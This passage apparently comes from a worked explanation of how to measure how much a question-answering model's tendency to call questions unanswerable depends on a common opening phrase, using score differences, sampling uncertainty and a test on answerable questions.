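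Whether the 6 points count as part of the 10-point target drop depends on which set the developer edits. Suppose the opening has the same effect on generated questions. Removing it from a third of the generated questions that have it would lower its frequency there to 60% and the same-source score to 88%. The in-domain difference would then fall from 14 points to 8, while the target drop would stay at 10. The opening contributes 6 points to the gap in both calculations, so the developer can subtract them from either the in-domain difference or the target drop, but not from both.

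The unexplained 4 points could come from other cues, unfamiliar wording or chance. With 500 human-written questions, the scores of 70% and 80% are each uncertain by about 4 points either way.

The 6 points also greatly understate how much the model relies on the opening, because the opening is common in both sets. Matching the sets on the opening would be over-control and hide even those 6 points. The developer should also add the opening to answerable questions. If the model then claims more often that they have no answer, the opening triggers the behaviour even when the question doesn't call for it.
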